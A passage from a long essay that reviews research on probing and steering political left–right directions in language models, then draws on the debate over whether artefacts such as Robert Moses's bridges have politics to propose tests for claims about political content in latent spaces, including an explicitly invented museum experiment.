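With 1,024 probes, some will do well by luck. To find out how well, Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the politicians and retrained the probes. The best correlations were then only about 0.15.

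Party membership accounts for most of the 0.85. The two parties in that Congress were similar in size and their members' scores hardly overlapped. A probe that could detect only party, and ordered the members of each party at random, would therefore have a rank correlation of about 0.75. In general,

overall correlation ≈ 0.75 + 0.25 × correlation within each party

so a result of 0.85 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 within the parties. The probes do more than separate Democrats from Republicans, but they are much worse at telling a moderate Republican from a very conservative one.

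Another control fits this reading. Kim and colleagues replaced each score y with sin(10y), which scrambles the order. For example, two conservatives with scores of 0.30 and 0.45 get 0.14 and −0.98. The probes still reached about 0.55, probably because the formula happens to give many Democrats high values and many Republicans low ones.

### What the names give away

Every prompt in this experiment names a politician, and the models' training data includes a great deal of text about politicians. The probes may therefore detect facts a model has learned about a person, such as "Elizabeth Warren is a Democrat", rather than a general representation of liberal and conservative ideas.

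To address this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts that named 400 American news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' slant by politically balanced panels. The probes could not have memorised these ratings, but the prompts still named the outlets, and the web has plenty of text about the politics of outlets such as Fox News.

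Kim and colleagues also ran the probes on essays that named no politician. As a model wrote about abortion, the reading moved to the liberal side at "a woman has the right to make decisions about her own body" and to the conservative side at the opposing argument. This is better evidence for a general representation, but they give examples and do not measure how often the readings are right.

In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) tested the role of names. He asked models to spell each politician's name backwards, a task unrelated to politics, and trained probes to predict voting scores from the activations. The table gives the rank correlation for the best head in each model.

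| Politicians and task | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress 2019–21, statement | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| US Congress 2019–21, name spelled backwards | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| US Congress 1999–2001, statement | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| European Parliament 1999–2004, statement | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.46 |

The results for names spelled backwards are close to the 0.75 that party membership alone would give. A name is apparently enough for the model to represent that person's party, even when the task doesn't require it. Asking for a political statement raises the result, but an abstract idea of left and right cannot account for all of the 0.85.

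The probes did much worse on members of the European Parliament. American politicians from the same years gave results almost as good as recent ones, so the time period doesn't explain the difference. Nourji suggests that European members appear less often in English text, that much of the writing about them is in other languages, and that the European left–right dimension may not match the American one. His experiment does not separate these explanations.

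He also found that the heads that worked best for Congress tended to work best for the European Parliament (the two rankings had correlations of 0.85 to 0.92). This shows that political information is in similar heads, but two probes can use different directions within the same head. Kim and colleagues ran a stricter test by applying the American probe, without retraining, to 411 parties outside the United States. The overall correlation was 0.53. It was 0.92 in New Zealand and 0.85 in the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries. The direction the probe found in Llama-2 is therefore better described as an American left–right direction than as a universal one.

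### A direction learned from tweets

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B only the text of each of 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, which avoids the problem of names in the prompt. Tam trained a probe at every layer to predict the tweet author's party from the activations at the last token.

Tam reports the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the earliest layers the AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70, and from layer 14 onward it was above 0.92. She chose layer 18 for her experiments, where the AUC was 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets left out of the training.

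When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time. She concludes that the model encodes much more partisan information than its answers show. Comparing the probe's AUC with the model's accuracy overstates the gap, because the two measure different things. At layer 18, the average scores of the two parties were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a single cut-off would classify about 83 per cent of tweets correctly. The probe also learned from labelled examples, whereas the model had to answer without any.

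The result may also depend on who wrote the tweets. Congress has only 535 voting members at a time, so the collection must contain many tweets by the same people, and Tam does not report keeping the members in the training data separate from those in the test data. She gives the Republican senator Rand Paul's "Happy Festivus" tweets, which he posts every December, as an example of tweets with no partisan signal. But if some of them are in the training data, a probe can learn to associate Festivus with Republicans and classify the rest correctly. Training on some members and testing on others would show how much of the 0.945 comes from recognising individuals. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem because each politician occurred only once in their data.

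Tam also broke the activations into 32,768 features with a sparse autoencoder. Of the ten features that contributed most to predicting party, five were recognisably political. The 30 tweets that most strongly activated one of them were all by Republicans, and attacked the administration over issues such as immigration and the tax authority. Another responded to tweets about voting rights, and its top 30 were all by Democrats. A third responded to angry language from either party, and its top 30 were split 16 to 14. The probe's direction therefore combines political themes with other properties of tweets.

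### Steering

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use what the probe detects. Kim and colleagues therefore shifted the activations of selected heads along the probes' directions while the models wrote short statements on nine issues, such as immigration and gun control. They varied the strength of the shift, α, from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative).

GPT-4o rated the 1,134 statements for political slant. On a sample of 21, its ratings agreed closely with the average rating from ten people chosen for political balance. The correlation between α and slant was 0.61 in Llama-2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. Without steering, Llama-2 wrote that everyone should have the right to marry the person they love. At α = 20, it wrote that marriage should be between a man and a woman. Values of α above 30 or below −30 made most of the text incoherent.

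Steering also worked on events that took place after Llama-2's training data ended. Given a neutral summary of a law to promote nuclear power, the model wrote in support of the law whichever way the researchers steered it. It mentioned communities harmed by pollution when steered left and dependence on Russia and China when steered right. Steering thus affects the reasons a model gives as well as the side it takes.

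The effect of steering depended heavily on the layer. In Llama-2, steering the heads in the first 21 layers changed the slant (a correlation of 0.54), while steering those in the last 11 had almost no effect (−0.02). Yet one of those later heads, in layer 26, predicted voting scores almost as well as the best head in the model. Political information can therefore be easy to read in layers where changing it has almost no effect on the answer.

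Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B on 150 prompts by adding a vector along her left-right direction to the model's activations, with 15 to 30 per cent of their length. When pushed left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for insurance that covers every American. When pushed right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the words to a real Republican congressman. Tam could find no source for this or for many similar quotations. The people quoted were real and usually belonged to the side she had pushed the model towards, so the direction seems to be linked to knowledge of people's political affiliations.

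Pushing the model left or right also changed its answers to some prompts without political content. Asked for the best places to move to, it suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when pushed right. Its advice about home energy sources stayed much the same.

Tam calls these changes "systematic and predictable", but she gives examples instead of counts, and some of the examples don't fit. Enlarging the Supreme Court has mainly been a Democratic proposal, yet the leftward push produced an invented quotation in which Barack Obama called it a "grave threat" to democracy, while the rightward push produced an argument that a court of 13 judges would be constitutional. On repealing Obamacare, both pushes produced arguments against repeal. Tam reasonably treats this as a change in style with the same content, but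 that means the position did not change.

Counting these cases would show how typical they are. People who didn't know the direction of the push could rate all the answers, along with unsteered answers and answers pushed the same distance in a random direction. The random pushes would be especially useful for judging the invented quotations, since any large disturbance might make a model less accurate.

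Tam also argues that the model infers its user's party and adapts its answers to it. Her steering experiments don't test this, because she shifted the activations along the partisan direction herself. To test it, one could put a Republican or a Democratic message before the same question, check whether the message shifts the activations along that direction, and see whether removing the direction makes the answers alike.

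### Removing the direction

If a model's partisanship lay along one direction, removing that direction should make its answers neutral. Tam tried this at layer 18 by removing each activation's component along the probe's direction, a procedure called ablation.

The results were uneven. The model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a bland description of a senator from Vermont, and it listed benefits and costs of a higher minimum wage. But it continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", a conservative argument, and it predicted that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis, a liberal one. Tam concludes that removal reduces partisan content but does not guarantee neutrality.

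She suggests that a lean could be spread over all of the model's weights, that partisanship could occupy several directions, or that later layers could rebuild what the ablation removed. Another of her results makes the second explanation likely. The simplest partisan direction, which runs from the average Democratic vector to the average Republican one, had an AUC of 0.715, far below the probe's 0.945. The probe's direction must therefore be a different one.

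For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is the sum of a party value (1 for Republicans, −1 for Democrats) and a topic value, and the second is the topic value alone. On a topic with the value 3, a Republican tweet is at (4, 3) and a Democratic one at (2, 3).

Over many topics, the first number doesn't predict party well because topic also affects it. A trained probe does better by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives exactly 1 or −1. Ablating the probe's direction makes the two numbers equal without changing their sum, so the Republican tweet moves to (3.5, 3.5) and the Democratic one to (2.5, 2.5). The probe now gives 0 for both tweets, but a later layer that adds the two numbers still gets 7 for the Republican tweet and 5 for the Democratic one.

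Political information may remain in the model even if a probe fails after ablation. To find out, researchers would have to train a new probe on the changed activations and also check the model's answers.

Completely removing a model's representation of partisanship might not be desirable, because without it the model could not find the partisan phrases in a text it was asked to make neutral. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, asked Llama-2 to rewrite 240 political statements in neutral language. Without steering, the model turned a sentence about transgender pupils into one about balancing privacy and inclusion. When steered left, it added "systemic oppression" but still presented the result as neutral.

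### Other tasks and more dimensions

Zhang also tested whether the direction that Kim and colleagues found works for tasks other than writing. He asked three models whether political statements leaned liberal or conservative. When he pushed Llama-2 to the left, it called more statements conservative, much as a committed left-winger might see a moderate as right-wing. Llama-3.1 mostly did the opposite, calling more statements liberal.

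Simulated voting was harder to steer. Zhang told the models to answer as a liberal or a conservative and asked whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. When answering as liberals, the models chose Biden almost regardless of steering. When they answered as conservatives, steering shifted Llama-3.1's votes in the expected direction and barely changed Qwen-2.5's, while Llama-2 chose Biden more often when steered to the right. Zhang suggests that political discussion and candidate choice depend on partly separate structures. Training to avoid controversial answers about elections could also partly explain why the votes were harder to steer.

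A single political direction is therefore of limited use to a developer or an auditor. Steering a model along that direction to make its essays more balanced might make the same model worse at detecting bias, and a setting that works for one model may have the reverse effect in another.

Left and right may also be too coarse a division. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, point out that France's National Front is commonly called far right but supports some left-wing economic policies. They divided politics into economic, diplomatic, civil and social dimensions. They had GPT-4o write opposing statements on each dimension, based on 970 news headlines, and used these statements to find a direction for each side of each dimension in eight models.

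At layer 8 of a Llama 3 model, the directions for economic equality (on the left) and state authority (on the right) were closely aligned, with a cosine similarity of 0.85. At layer 28, their similarity was −0.17. An auditor who looked only at layer 8 might conclude that the model represents equality and authoritarianism as the same thing, but layer 28 does not support that conclusion.

Probes trained on a single left–right axis did well on statements like those in the training data but worse on statements from political questionnaires. Probes for separate political dimensions generalized better, which supports using several dimensions instead of one. However, one program generated all the training statements from a short list of keywords, so the directions may partly reflect the way that program phrases statements.

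Political topics can remain linked inside a model even when they have separate directions. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues examine why further training on one political topic also shifts a model's positions on others.

### Conversations and personas

All these methods assume that a direction keeps its meaning across contexts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that it may not. They identified directions for properties such as factuality and tracked them through conversations. Information represented as factual at the start of a conversation could be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. These changes affected information relevant to the conversation, while the representation of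 general knowledge mostly stayed the same. Steering along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, found something similar for politics. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a one-sentence instruction to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican, and recorded its activations for about 9,500 common words. For each instruction, they built semantic axes and scored every word on them. The table shows how closely words' scores towards "liberal" correlated with their scores towards "good".

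| Instruction | Correlation of "liberal" with "good" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| Helpful AI assistant | 0.21 |
| Liberal Democrat | 0.75 |
| Conservative Republican | −0.79 |

Seven other models changed in much the same way, and the changes resembled the differences between word embeddings trained on liberal texts and on conservative ones. The changes also predicted how the model behaved when Kozlowski and colleagues pushed it along one axis. The effect on its ratings along other axes followed the geometry of its current persona better than that of the opposite one.

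The researchers rebuilt the axes in the table for each condition, so they also trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements, with no persona, and kept these fixed. The probes still worked on ordinary statements in nearly every case. But for conservative moral positions, such as those about abortion or gun ownership, the median probability that a position was acceptable was between 3 and 21 per cent under the liberal persona and between 67 and 97 per cent under the conservative one, depending on the type of probe.

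A claim about a language model's political geometry therefore needs to specify the instruction as well as the layer. The weights were the same in all four conditions, yet "liberal" was close to "good" in one and far from it in another. This gives some support to Chatonsky's view that a latent space does not have fixed politics. It also fits Boisnard's objection, since the model had learned both arrangements from partisan text and the instruction determined which one appeared.

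### Which way a model leans by default

The probes on politicians and tweets test whether a model distinguishes left from right, and the steering experiments test whether that distinction affects its output. Neither shows that the model leans left or right by default, because a model can be steered in both directions whether or not it does.

Finding a model's political lean requires looking at its unsteered answers. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o rated the statements that all three models wrote without steering (α = 0) as slightly liberal on average. The probes seemed to show the opposite, with a slightly conservative average reading (0.05 in Llama-2 and Vicuna, 0.14 in Mistral) on other unsteered texts, mostly overviews of the same nine issues.

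The two results need not conflict. The rated statements began with "I believe that", which invites an opinion, whereas the overviews often set out both sides. The probes had also learned their scale from prompts about politicians, so zero on that scale may not be the political midpoint for an essay. As with the masks, a small positive or negative score is hard to interpret without a baseline.

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec et al., 2026) measured the default political positions of seven commercial models available in May 2026, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The models rated their agreement with 70 political statements, first with no persona and then with twelve ideological personas. Without a persona, six of the seven scored as economically left-wing and socially progressive. The seventh, Grok 4.3, was also socially progressive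 but slightly right of centre on economics.

The personas accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in economic positions and 93 per cent in social ones, while differences between models accounted for less than 3 per cent. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the first two figures are high partly because they chose personas from across the political spectrum. The default still matters, since many people use a chatbot without giving it a political persona.

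A model's existing political lean can make steering look stronger in one direction than the other. Under the strongest economic personas, the models moved an average of 52 points to the right but only 38 to the left, on scales from 0 to 100. They had started on the left and so had further to go to the right, which means the larger shift doesn't show that they follow right-wing instructions more readily. They ended slightly closer to the left-wing extreme under left-wing personas than to the right-wing extreme under right-wing ones.

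A model's average position can also hide how often it takes a side. When given no persona, Qwen3.6 Max Preview chose the neutral answer 82 per cent of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite chose it only 6 per cent of the time. These tests examined only the models' answers, so they cannot show what produced the neutral ones.

In the persona study, the model tended by default to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones. Yet inside the network, with no instruction, how far a word lay towards "liberal" was unrelated to how far it lay towards "good". An auditor who measured only the general link between the two words would have seen apparent neutrality and missed the lean in the model's answers.

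Some of these endorsements, however, do not show a political lean. The study's factual claims concerned matters such as climate change and election fraud, where one party's usual position may be better supported. A model that rejects the claim of massive fraud in the 2020 election agrees with most Democrats, but also with the courts and election officials who examined the evidence. Moral questions have no comparable check, so any lean measured on them depends more on the choice of baseline.

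Developers can change a model's defaults without removing its political distinctions. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares a language model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, and argues that this training leaves the partisan structure intact. Its analysis suggests that the shift between the two versions did not come from features for policy positions. It tested this by steering two policy features and three features for style, such as formal language. The test used only 12 prompts, but the argument is consistent with the distinction between what a model says by default and what it represents internally.

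Hu and colleagues saw a possible case of this in Mistral. They asked the model for its view on taxing the rich to help the poor, pushed it to the right, and applied the logit lens to its intermediate layers. In most of the later layers the leading word was "negative", but in the last two it was "subject", the beginning of an answer that the question is subjective. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a safeguard that overrides an internal opinion. The example shows that late layers can hide a political tendency, but not that Mistral had one of its own, since the researchers had pushed it to the right.

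A neutral answer can also come from a lack of knowledge. *Beyond the Surface* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) uses "ideological depth" to mean how robust and complex a model's internal political representations are. According to Bućan and colleagues, this line of work found that some models have far richer political features than others, and that refusals often come from a lack of ability rather than from safety rules. For example, a model that declines to compare two parties' tax plans may be avoiding a partisan answer, or it may be unable to tell the plans apart.

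## What a claim of political content has to establish

Philosophers and historians have long argued over whether roads, machines and weapons can be political. Their debate is useful here because it led people to check a famous example and produced a clear argument that no object can contain values.

### Moulding machines and low bridges

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) defined politics as "arrangements of power and authority in human associations" and the activities within those arrangements. He described two ways a technology can be political.

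In the first, the design of a particular device settles a dispute in a community. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed moulding machines in his Chicago factory for about $500,000. They made worse castings than the earlier process, at a higher price, and the factory abandoned them after three years. By then McCormick had achieved his aim of getting rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union.

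For Winner, a technology can also be political because it requires a certain political arrangement, or at least fits it much better than others. His clearest case is the atom bomb, which he thought even a democracy must keep under a rigid chain of command.

Claims about latent spaces mostly concern the first way. Watanabe's theorem requires the weights to be unequal but doesn't determine what they are. One could argue that training large models favours rich companies, which would be a case of the second way. But that would apply to both CLIP and SigLIP, so it couldn't explain why they rank African masks differently.

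Winner thought a design could be political without a bad intention behind it. After California farms adopted a mechanical tomato harvester costing more than $50,000, the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. About 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. As far as Winner knew, nobody had argued that a plot had caused these losses.

His most famous example does involve an intention. Robert Moses built roads and parks in and around New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. According to Winner, Moses made about 200 overpasses on Long Island too low for twelve-foot buses. This kept poor and Black people, who normally used public transport, off his parkways and limited their access to the park at Jones Beach. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses.

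*Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) found that the evidence for Moses's intention consisted of two interviews given to Caro decades later. Parkways throughout the United States already banned buses and lorries, apparently with one exception, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. Black visitors could also reach the Long Island beaches by other routes. A Manhattan Institute article mentions a 1937 timetable with several daily buses from Flushing, Queens, to Jones Beach. It also quotes the historian Kenneth Jackson, who attributes the height of the bridges to cost.

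In *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, the historian Thomas Campanella (2017) describes how he then measured the bridges. He compared 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on three parkways begun slightly earlier. Braverman (2017) quotes the averages in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*.

| Parkway | Average clearance |
|---|---|
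| Southern State (Moses) | 2.73 m |
| Bronx River | 2.94 m |
| Hutchinson River | 3.08 m |
| Saw Mill River | 3.13 m |

Campanella concluded that the engineer who told Caro the story was apparently right. But according to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, Campanella also held that the ban on buses protected the look of the parkways and had nothing to do with race.

These measurements are better evidence of Moses's intentions than of his bridges' effects. The average bridge on any of the four parkways would have stopped a twelve-foot (3.66-metre) bus, unless the bus could fit under the middle of an arch, but the law banned buses from all four anyway. Moses may well have wanted low bridges to exclude people, yet the missing 21 to 40 centimetres of clearance may have excluded hardly anyone at the time. A legislature can repeal a ban more easily than it can rebuild 20 bridges,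 so the low clearance could still matter later.

### Pitt's argument against values in objects

The philosopher Joseph Pitt doubts that even a proven intention would put a value into a bridge. Pitt (2014), in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies*, defends the view that technology is neutral and only people have values. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), reconstructs the argument as follows:

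1. An artefact contains values, in more than a trivial sense, only if people can identify those values empirically in the artefact.
2. Nobody can identify values empirically in an artefact.
3. Therefore artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

The trivial sense is that decisions about technology involve values because all human decisions do. Pitt supports the second premise by asking where in the overpass Moses's racism is. He sees bricks, stones and pavement, and asks what colour a value is and how much it weighs. Defenders of formal neutrality argue similarly that no number in a vector is the political one.

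Pitt also makes what Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, call the argument from too many values. Many people help make an artefact, each with their own values, and its users add more. The president of Pitt's university may value its football stadium for the prestige it brings, while the players see it as a route to a professional career. Pitt thinks it would be arbitrary to pick one of these as the value the stadium contains. The same difficulty seems worse for CLIP, since hundreds of millions of captions contributed to its latent space.

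Miller rejects both premises. He answers the first by arguing that values in technology are often effective because people don't notice them. Bars that divide a city bench into seats prevent homeless people from sleeping there, and most passers-by never think about why the bars are there. He answers the second by proposing that we can find values by asking why an artefact has the features it has. An artefact embodies a value if it has a function that reflects the value, the function requires certain physical features, and those features have no other reasonable justification.

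The last condition is hard to meet. Someone could defend the bars on the bench as armrests. Cost might reasonably justify the height of Moses's bridges, a problem Miller avoids by assuming for the sake of argument that Winner's story is true. The condition is probably too strict for latent spaces, because nearly every feature of a trained network can be justified on the grounds that it reduces the training error.

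Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees with Miller that technology can contain values but finds his refutation unconvincing. Heyndels argues that the first premise still stands, because people could identify the purpose of the bars even if they usually overlook it. Miller also points out that a danger sign expresses the value of safety. Heyndels replies, on behalf of those who consider technology neutral, that the sign's message expresses this value but its metal does not.

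Heyndels's own objection is that Pitt treats artefacts as mere physical objects. Physical properties alone can't show that a hammer is a bad one, because calling it bad presupposes that it is for something. Artefacts have functions, and researchers can discover them. Historians study what designers intended, and sociologists study effects that nobody intended. One of his examples, taken from Miller, is a Hewlett-Packard camera that in 2009 followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Such a camera can contribute to inequality whatever its designers intended.

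This answers the version of formal neutrality that describes a latent space as nothing but numbers. The description is true but leaves out what the numbers are for, which in CLIP's case is matching pictures with texts. However, Heyndels admits that it is easy for something to have a function in this broad sense, since even a water bottle on a desk contributes to the global economy. To show that a space contributes to something political, a critic needs evidence about that particular space.

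### Five tests for a latent space

The debate about artefacts and the experiments on neural networks suggest five things that a critic should show:

- alternative: a feasible network would order things differently;
- cause: the ordering results from a particular choice of data, architecture or objective;
- stability: it survives other wordings and other admissible geometries;
- effect: it changes what a system does;
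- standard: the critic decided what would count as political before seeing the results.

One could object to each of them that it asks too much.

A claim of political content should show that a different network could do the job about as well. If every network that did the job well ranked the masks in the same order, that order would probably follow from the job or from the world. Winner noticed that for his examples of the first kind, one can easily imagine a similar device with very different political consequences. The same should be true of a latent space. A network that ranked the masks differently but could no longer recognise a horse would not be a serious alternative.

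A critic can meet this demand even for the atom bomb, which Winner thinks political precisely because every version needs the same chain of command. In such cases the critic can argue for doing without the technology. The test also doesn't always require anyone to train a new model, since CLIP already provides a different ordering from SigLIP's.

What is feasible also changes over time. Miller observes that engineers could have made the New York subway accessible to disabled people when they first designed it, but that doing so now is nearly impossible. A critic should therefore ask what developers could have done when they made their choice.

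A claim of political content has to establish what caused the pattern it describes. Prejudice, cost, the look of the parkway and the ban on buses could all explain a low bridge. The masks' position in SigLIP could likewise come from the captions, the loss, the masks' resemblance to Picassos or chance. Tracing the cause also answers Pitt's argument from too many values. Researchers can change one choice, hold the others fixed and see what happens to the ordering, without deciding whose values the latent space contains overall.

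Outsiders usually can't do this, because they lack the money to train large models and often can't see the data. It would be unfair if a company could escape criticism by keeping its captions secret. But some criticisms can be made without identifying the cause of the problem. The man whom the camera failed to follow, for example, could complain without knowing anything about its software. A critic who says that captions made a latent space political does need to show that they did, but can reasonably ask the company to run the experiment or release the data.

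**Stability.** In the study of works from the Metropolitan Museum, two models swapped ranks when the researchers replaced one pair of phrases for artistic value with another. The stretching example showed that an inner layer's cosines can change while the outputs stay the same. A geometry is admissible if it preserves both the network's outputs and the operations people use the vectors for. For a CLIP search engine, this rules out most stretching.

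No two phrases mean exactly the same thing, so a defender of neutrality could always find one wording that gives a different result. To prevent this, the test can use the rule already suggested for the masks, which requires at least eight of ten pairs written in advance to agree with the prediction. If each pair were an independent coin toss, this would happen about 5.5 per cent of the time. Results for related phrases tend to be correlated, so the true risk of a false positive is higher.

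Writing the list in advance also removes the temptation to search for a striking pair. Gröger and colleagues showed that taking the best of many comparisons inflates the similarity of two networks, and the same reasoning applies to phrases. If a researcher tried 20 unrelated, meaningless pairs and reported the most extreme in the expected direction, that pair would on average score about 1.9 standard deviations above chance. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling method would correct for this too, if applied to the artworks' labels instead of the captions.

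A claim of political content has to show that the content affects the network's output. A probe may find information that the network never uses. Steering experiments are more convincing because they change the network's internal activations and test whether the output changes too. For example, when Tam pushed a language model along a partisan direction, the model's advice about where to live changed.

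Critics can run a system on realistic inputs before anyone relies on it, so they don't have to wait until someone suffers harm. But one latent space may serve thousands of products, and no one can test them all. The claim should then name the use it concerns, such as searching a museum's collection, and leave the question open for other uses.

Unless the standard for political content is fixed in advance, opposite results can support the same conclusion. Boisnard attributes both the masks' high scores in SigLIP and their low scores in OpenAI CLIP to Western ways of classifying art. Either interpretation may be right, but if both are accepted, no score for the masks could count as evidence of neutrality.

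People sometimes recognise something as political only when they see it. Winner notes that it took the disability movement of the 1970s to draw attention to how buses, pavements and buildings shut people out of public life. A rule that admitted only standards chosen beforehand might have missed this exclusion. Researchers can avoid the problem by looking for unexpected patterns in one collection of artworks and testing them on a second.

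### A worked design

The following experiment would apply all five tests. The museum and all the numbers are invented.

Suppose a museum owns 1,000 sculptures, 300 by African makers and 700 by European ones. It fills its online gallery with the first 20 results of a search for "masterpieces of sculpture" and lists the rest only under "history and politics". Researchers suspect that captions linking African art with politics keep African works out of the gallery.

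The researchers prepare two sets of captions for the same training pictures. The original set contains the captions found on the web. For the balanced set, they edit those captions so that the ones for African and European art mention politics equally often. They train networks on each set with CLIP's loss and with SigLIP's. For each of the four combinations, they train five networks from different random seeds, which determine the starting weights. All 20 networks have the same architecture, batch size and length of training.

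Before training begins, the researchers write down ten pairs of phrases for political engagement and the standard they will apply. They will call the ordering political in this use if the original captions cause African works to lose at least two of the 20 places. They choose this standard because the gallery determines which makers the museum presents as artists, and the people excluded have reasonable grounds to dispute that. This is the narrow sense of "political", which concerns people's standing.

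The ordering is measured by pairing every African mask with every European carnival mask and counting how often the African one scores as more politically engaged. A result of 50 per cent would mean no difference. The count doesn't depend on where zero lies on the scale, and the fact that the masks are carved faces can't by itself produce a difference between the two groups.

The table gives averages over the five seeds and, for the percentages, over the ten pairs of phrases. The last two columns show two possible outcomes of the search.

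| Captions | Loss | African mask scores as more political | African works in gallery, outcome A | African works in gallery, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | CLIP | 80% | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Original | SigLIP | 84% | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Balanced | CLIP | 54% | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Balanced | SigLIP | 56% | 5.6 | 5.8 |

The average is 82 per cent with the original captions and 55 per cent with the balanced ones, a difference of 27 points. Between the two losses, the difference is only 3 points (67 per cent for CLIP and 70 per cent for SigLIP). To judge these differences, the researchers need to know how much networks vary by chance. Suppose that networks trained in the same way, apart from the seed, differ with a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between two averages of ten networks then has a standard error of

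4 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 1.8 points

The effect of the captions is about 15 times as large as this, so chance can't explain it. The effect of the loss is less than twice as large as this and may well be due to chance.

Outcome A supports a political reading. The original captions lower African works by an average of 3.7 places (2.0 against 5.7), more than the limit of two the researchers had set. The captions are the cause, and the balanced networks are a feasible alternative if they recognise objects about as well, say 71 per cent of the time instead of 72. The researchers would still have to check that at least eight of the ten pairs of phrases show an effect in the same direction.

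Outcome B shows only structure. The networks trained on the original captions have learned to associate African masks with politics, and the researchers know why. But the gallery contains almost the same number of African works whichever captions are used, so by the standard the researchers chose, the association isn't political in this use. It might be political in another use, such as a school using the same network to block political pictures, where it could also keep pupils from seeing African art.

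Other results would support different conclusions. If networks trained with the same captions and loss ranged from 45 to 90 per cent, the position of the masks would depend largely on the random seed. If changing the loss made a difference of 27 points and changing the captions a difference of 3, the loss would be the cause, not the captions. If the gallery changed but the political scores did not, the captions would have had a political effect that the chosen phrases failed to detect.

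Even outcome A doesn't prove that African works lost their places because the networks associate them with politics. Editing the captions may also have changed how often the word "sculpture" accompanies a mask. To check, the researchers could take the networks trained on the original captions, remove each picture's component along the political axis and repeat the search. If the number of African works rose from 2 to 5, the political axis would account for about four-fifths of the missing places. Removing the component along a random direction instead should make little difference.

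Training 20 large models would be expensive. Small ones would cost much less, but their results might not apply to a model of SigLIP's size.

### What defenders of neutrality have to show

Every useful network weights some properties more than others, so a defender of neutrality has to say which weighting is neutral and why. In the invented museum, there are at least three candidates. Given outcome A, the defender might call the networks trained on the original captions neutral because nobody tampered with their data, but that doesn't explain why their weighting is the neutral one.

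| Standard of neutrality | African works among the 20 |
|---|---|
| Their share of the collection (30%) | 6 |
| As many African works as European ones | 10 |
| Their share of visitors' clicks, say 10% | 2 |

The networks with the original captions meet the standard based on clicks. Those with the balanced captions come close to the standard based on the collection, and neither group comes close to equal numbers. Each standard has a drawback. The collection reflects what the museum chose to buy, clicks depend on what it has displayed before, and equal numbers don't account for the museum owning more European works. A defender may have good reasons for choosing one of these standards, but saying "it reflects the data" identifies a weighting without justifying it.

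Failing to find bias doesn't prove neutrality either. In outcome B, the original captions lowered African works by an average of 0.2 places. If networks trained the same way varied with a standard deviation of one place, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.7 to 1.1. The defender could conclude that the captions lowered the works by fewer than two places, but couldn't rule out a drop of one. With noisier measurements, even a large drop could go undetected.

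Heyndels mentions a weaker kind of neutrality, in which an artefact contains conflicting values that cancel one another out. He doubts that such a calculation makes sense, and the museum example shows why it might not. Every African work missing from the gallery appears under "history and politics", so the website has as many African works as before. But their makers have lost recognition as artists, and a place on the other page doesn't make up for that.

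Whether defenders carry the same burden as critics depends on what they claim. A company that advertises its model as neutral is making a factual claim and should support it with evidence, but someone who says only that nobody has yet shown a model to be political needs no experiment.

People can use either the belief that technology is political or the belief that it is neutral to excuse themselves, so questions of blame don't settle which side has the burden of proof, and neither belief should be the default. Pitt warns that people can escape responsibility by blaming their tools. Miller replies that belief in neutrality can have the same effect, and cites Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. Speer presented himself as concerned only with technical matters, and later wrote that he had exploited technicians' blind devotion to their tasks.

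### Whether critique needs tests

Some critics would reject the whole exercise because they think critique interprets things and doesn't test hypotheses. The sociologist Steve Woolgar made a related objection to Winner, which Joerges discusses, that any account of a technology's effects is one contestable version among others, so another author could tell the story of the bridges quite differently.

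Interpretation is unavoidable because no experiment can determine which phrases express political engagement or why it matters who appears in a sculpture gallery. Miller adds that scientific observation also depends on interpretation. Without a theory, J. J. Thomson's report of discovering the electron would do little more than describe water drops behaving oddly near charged plates.

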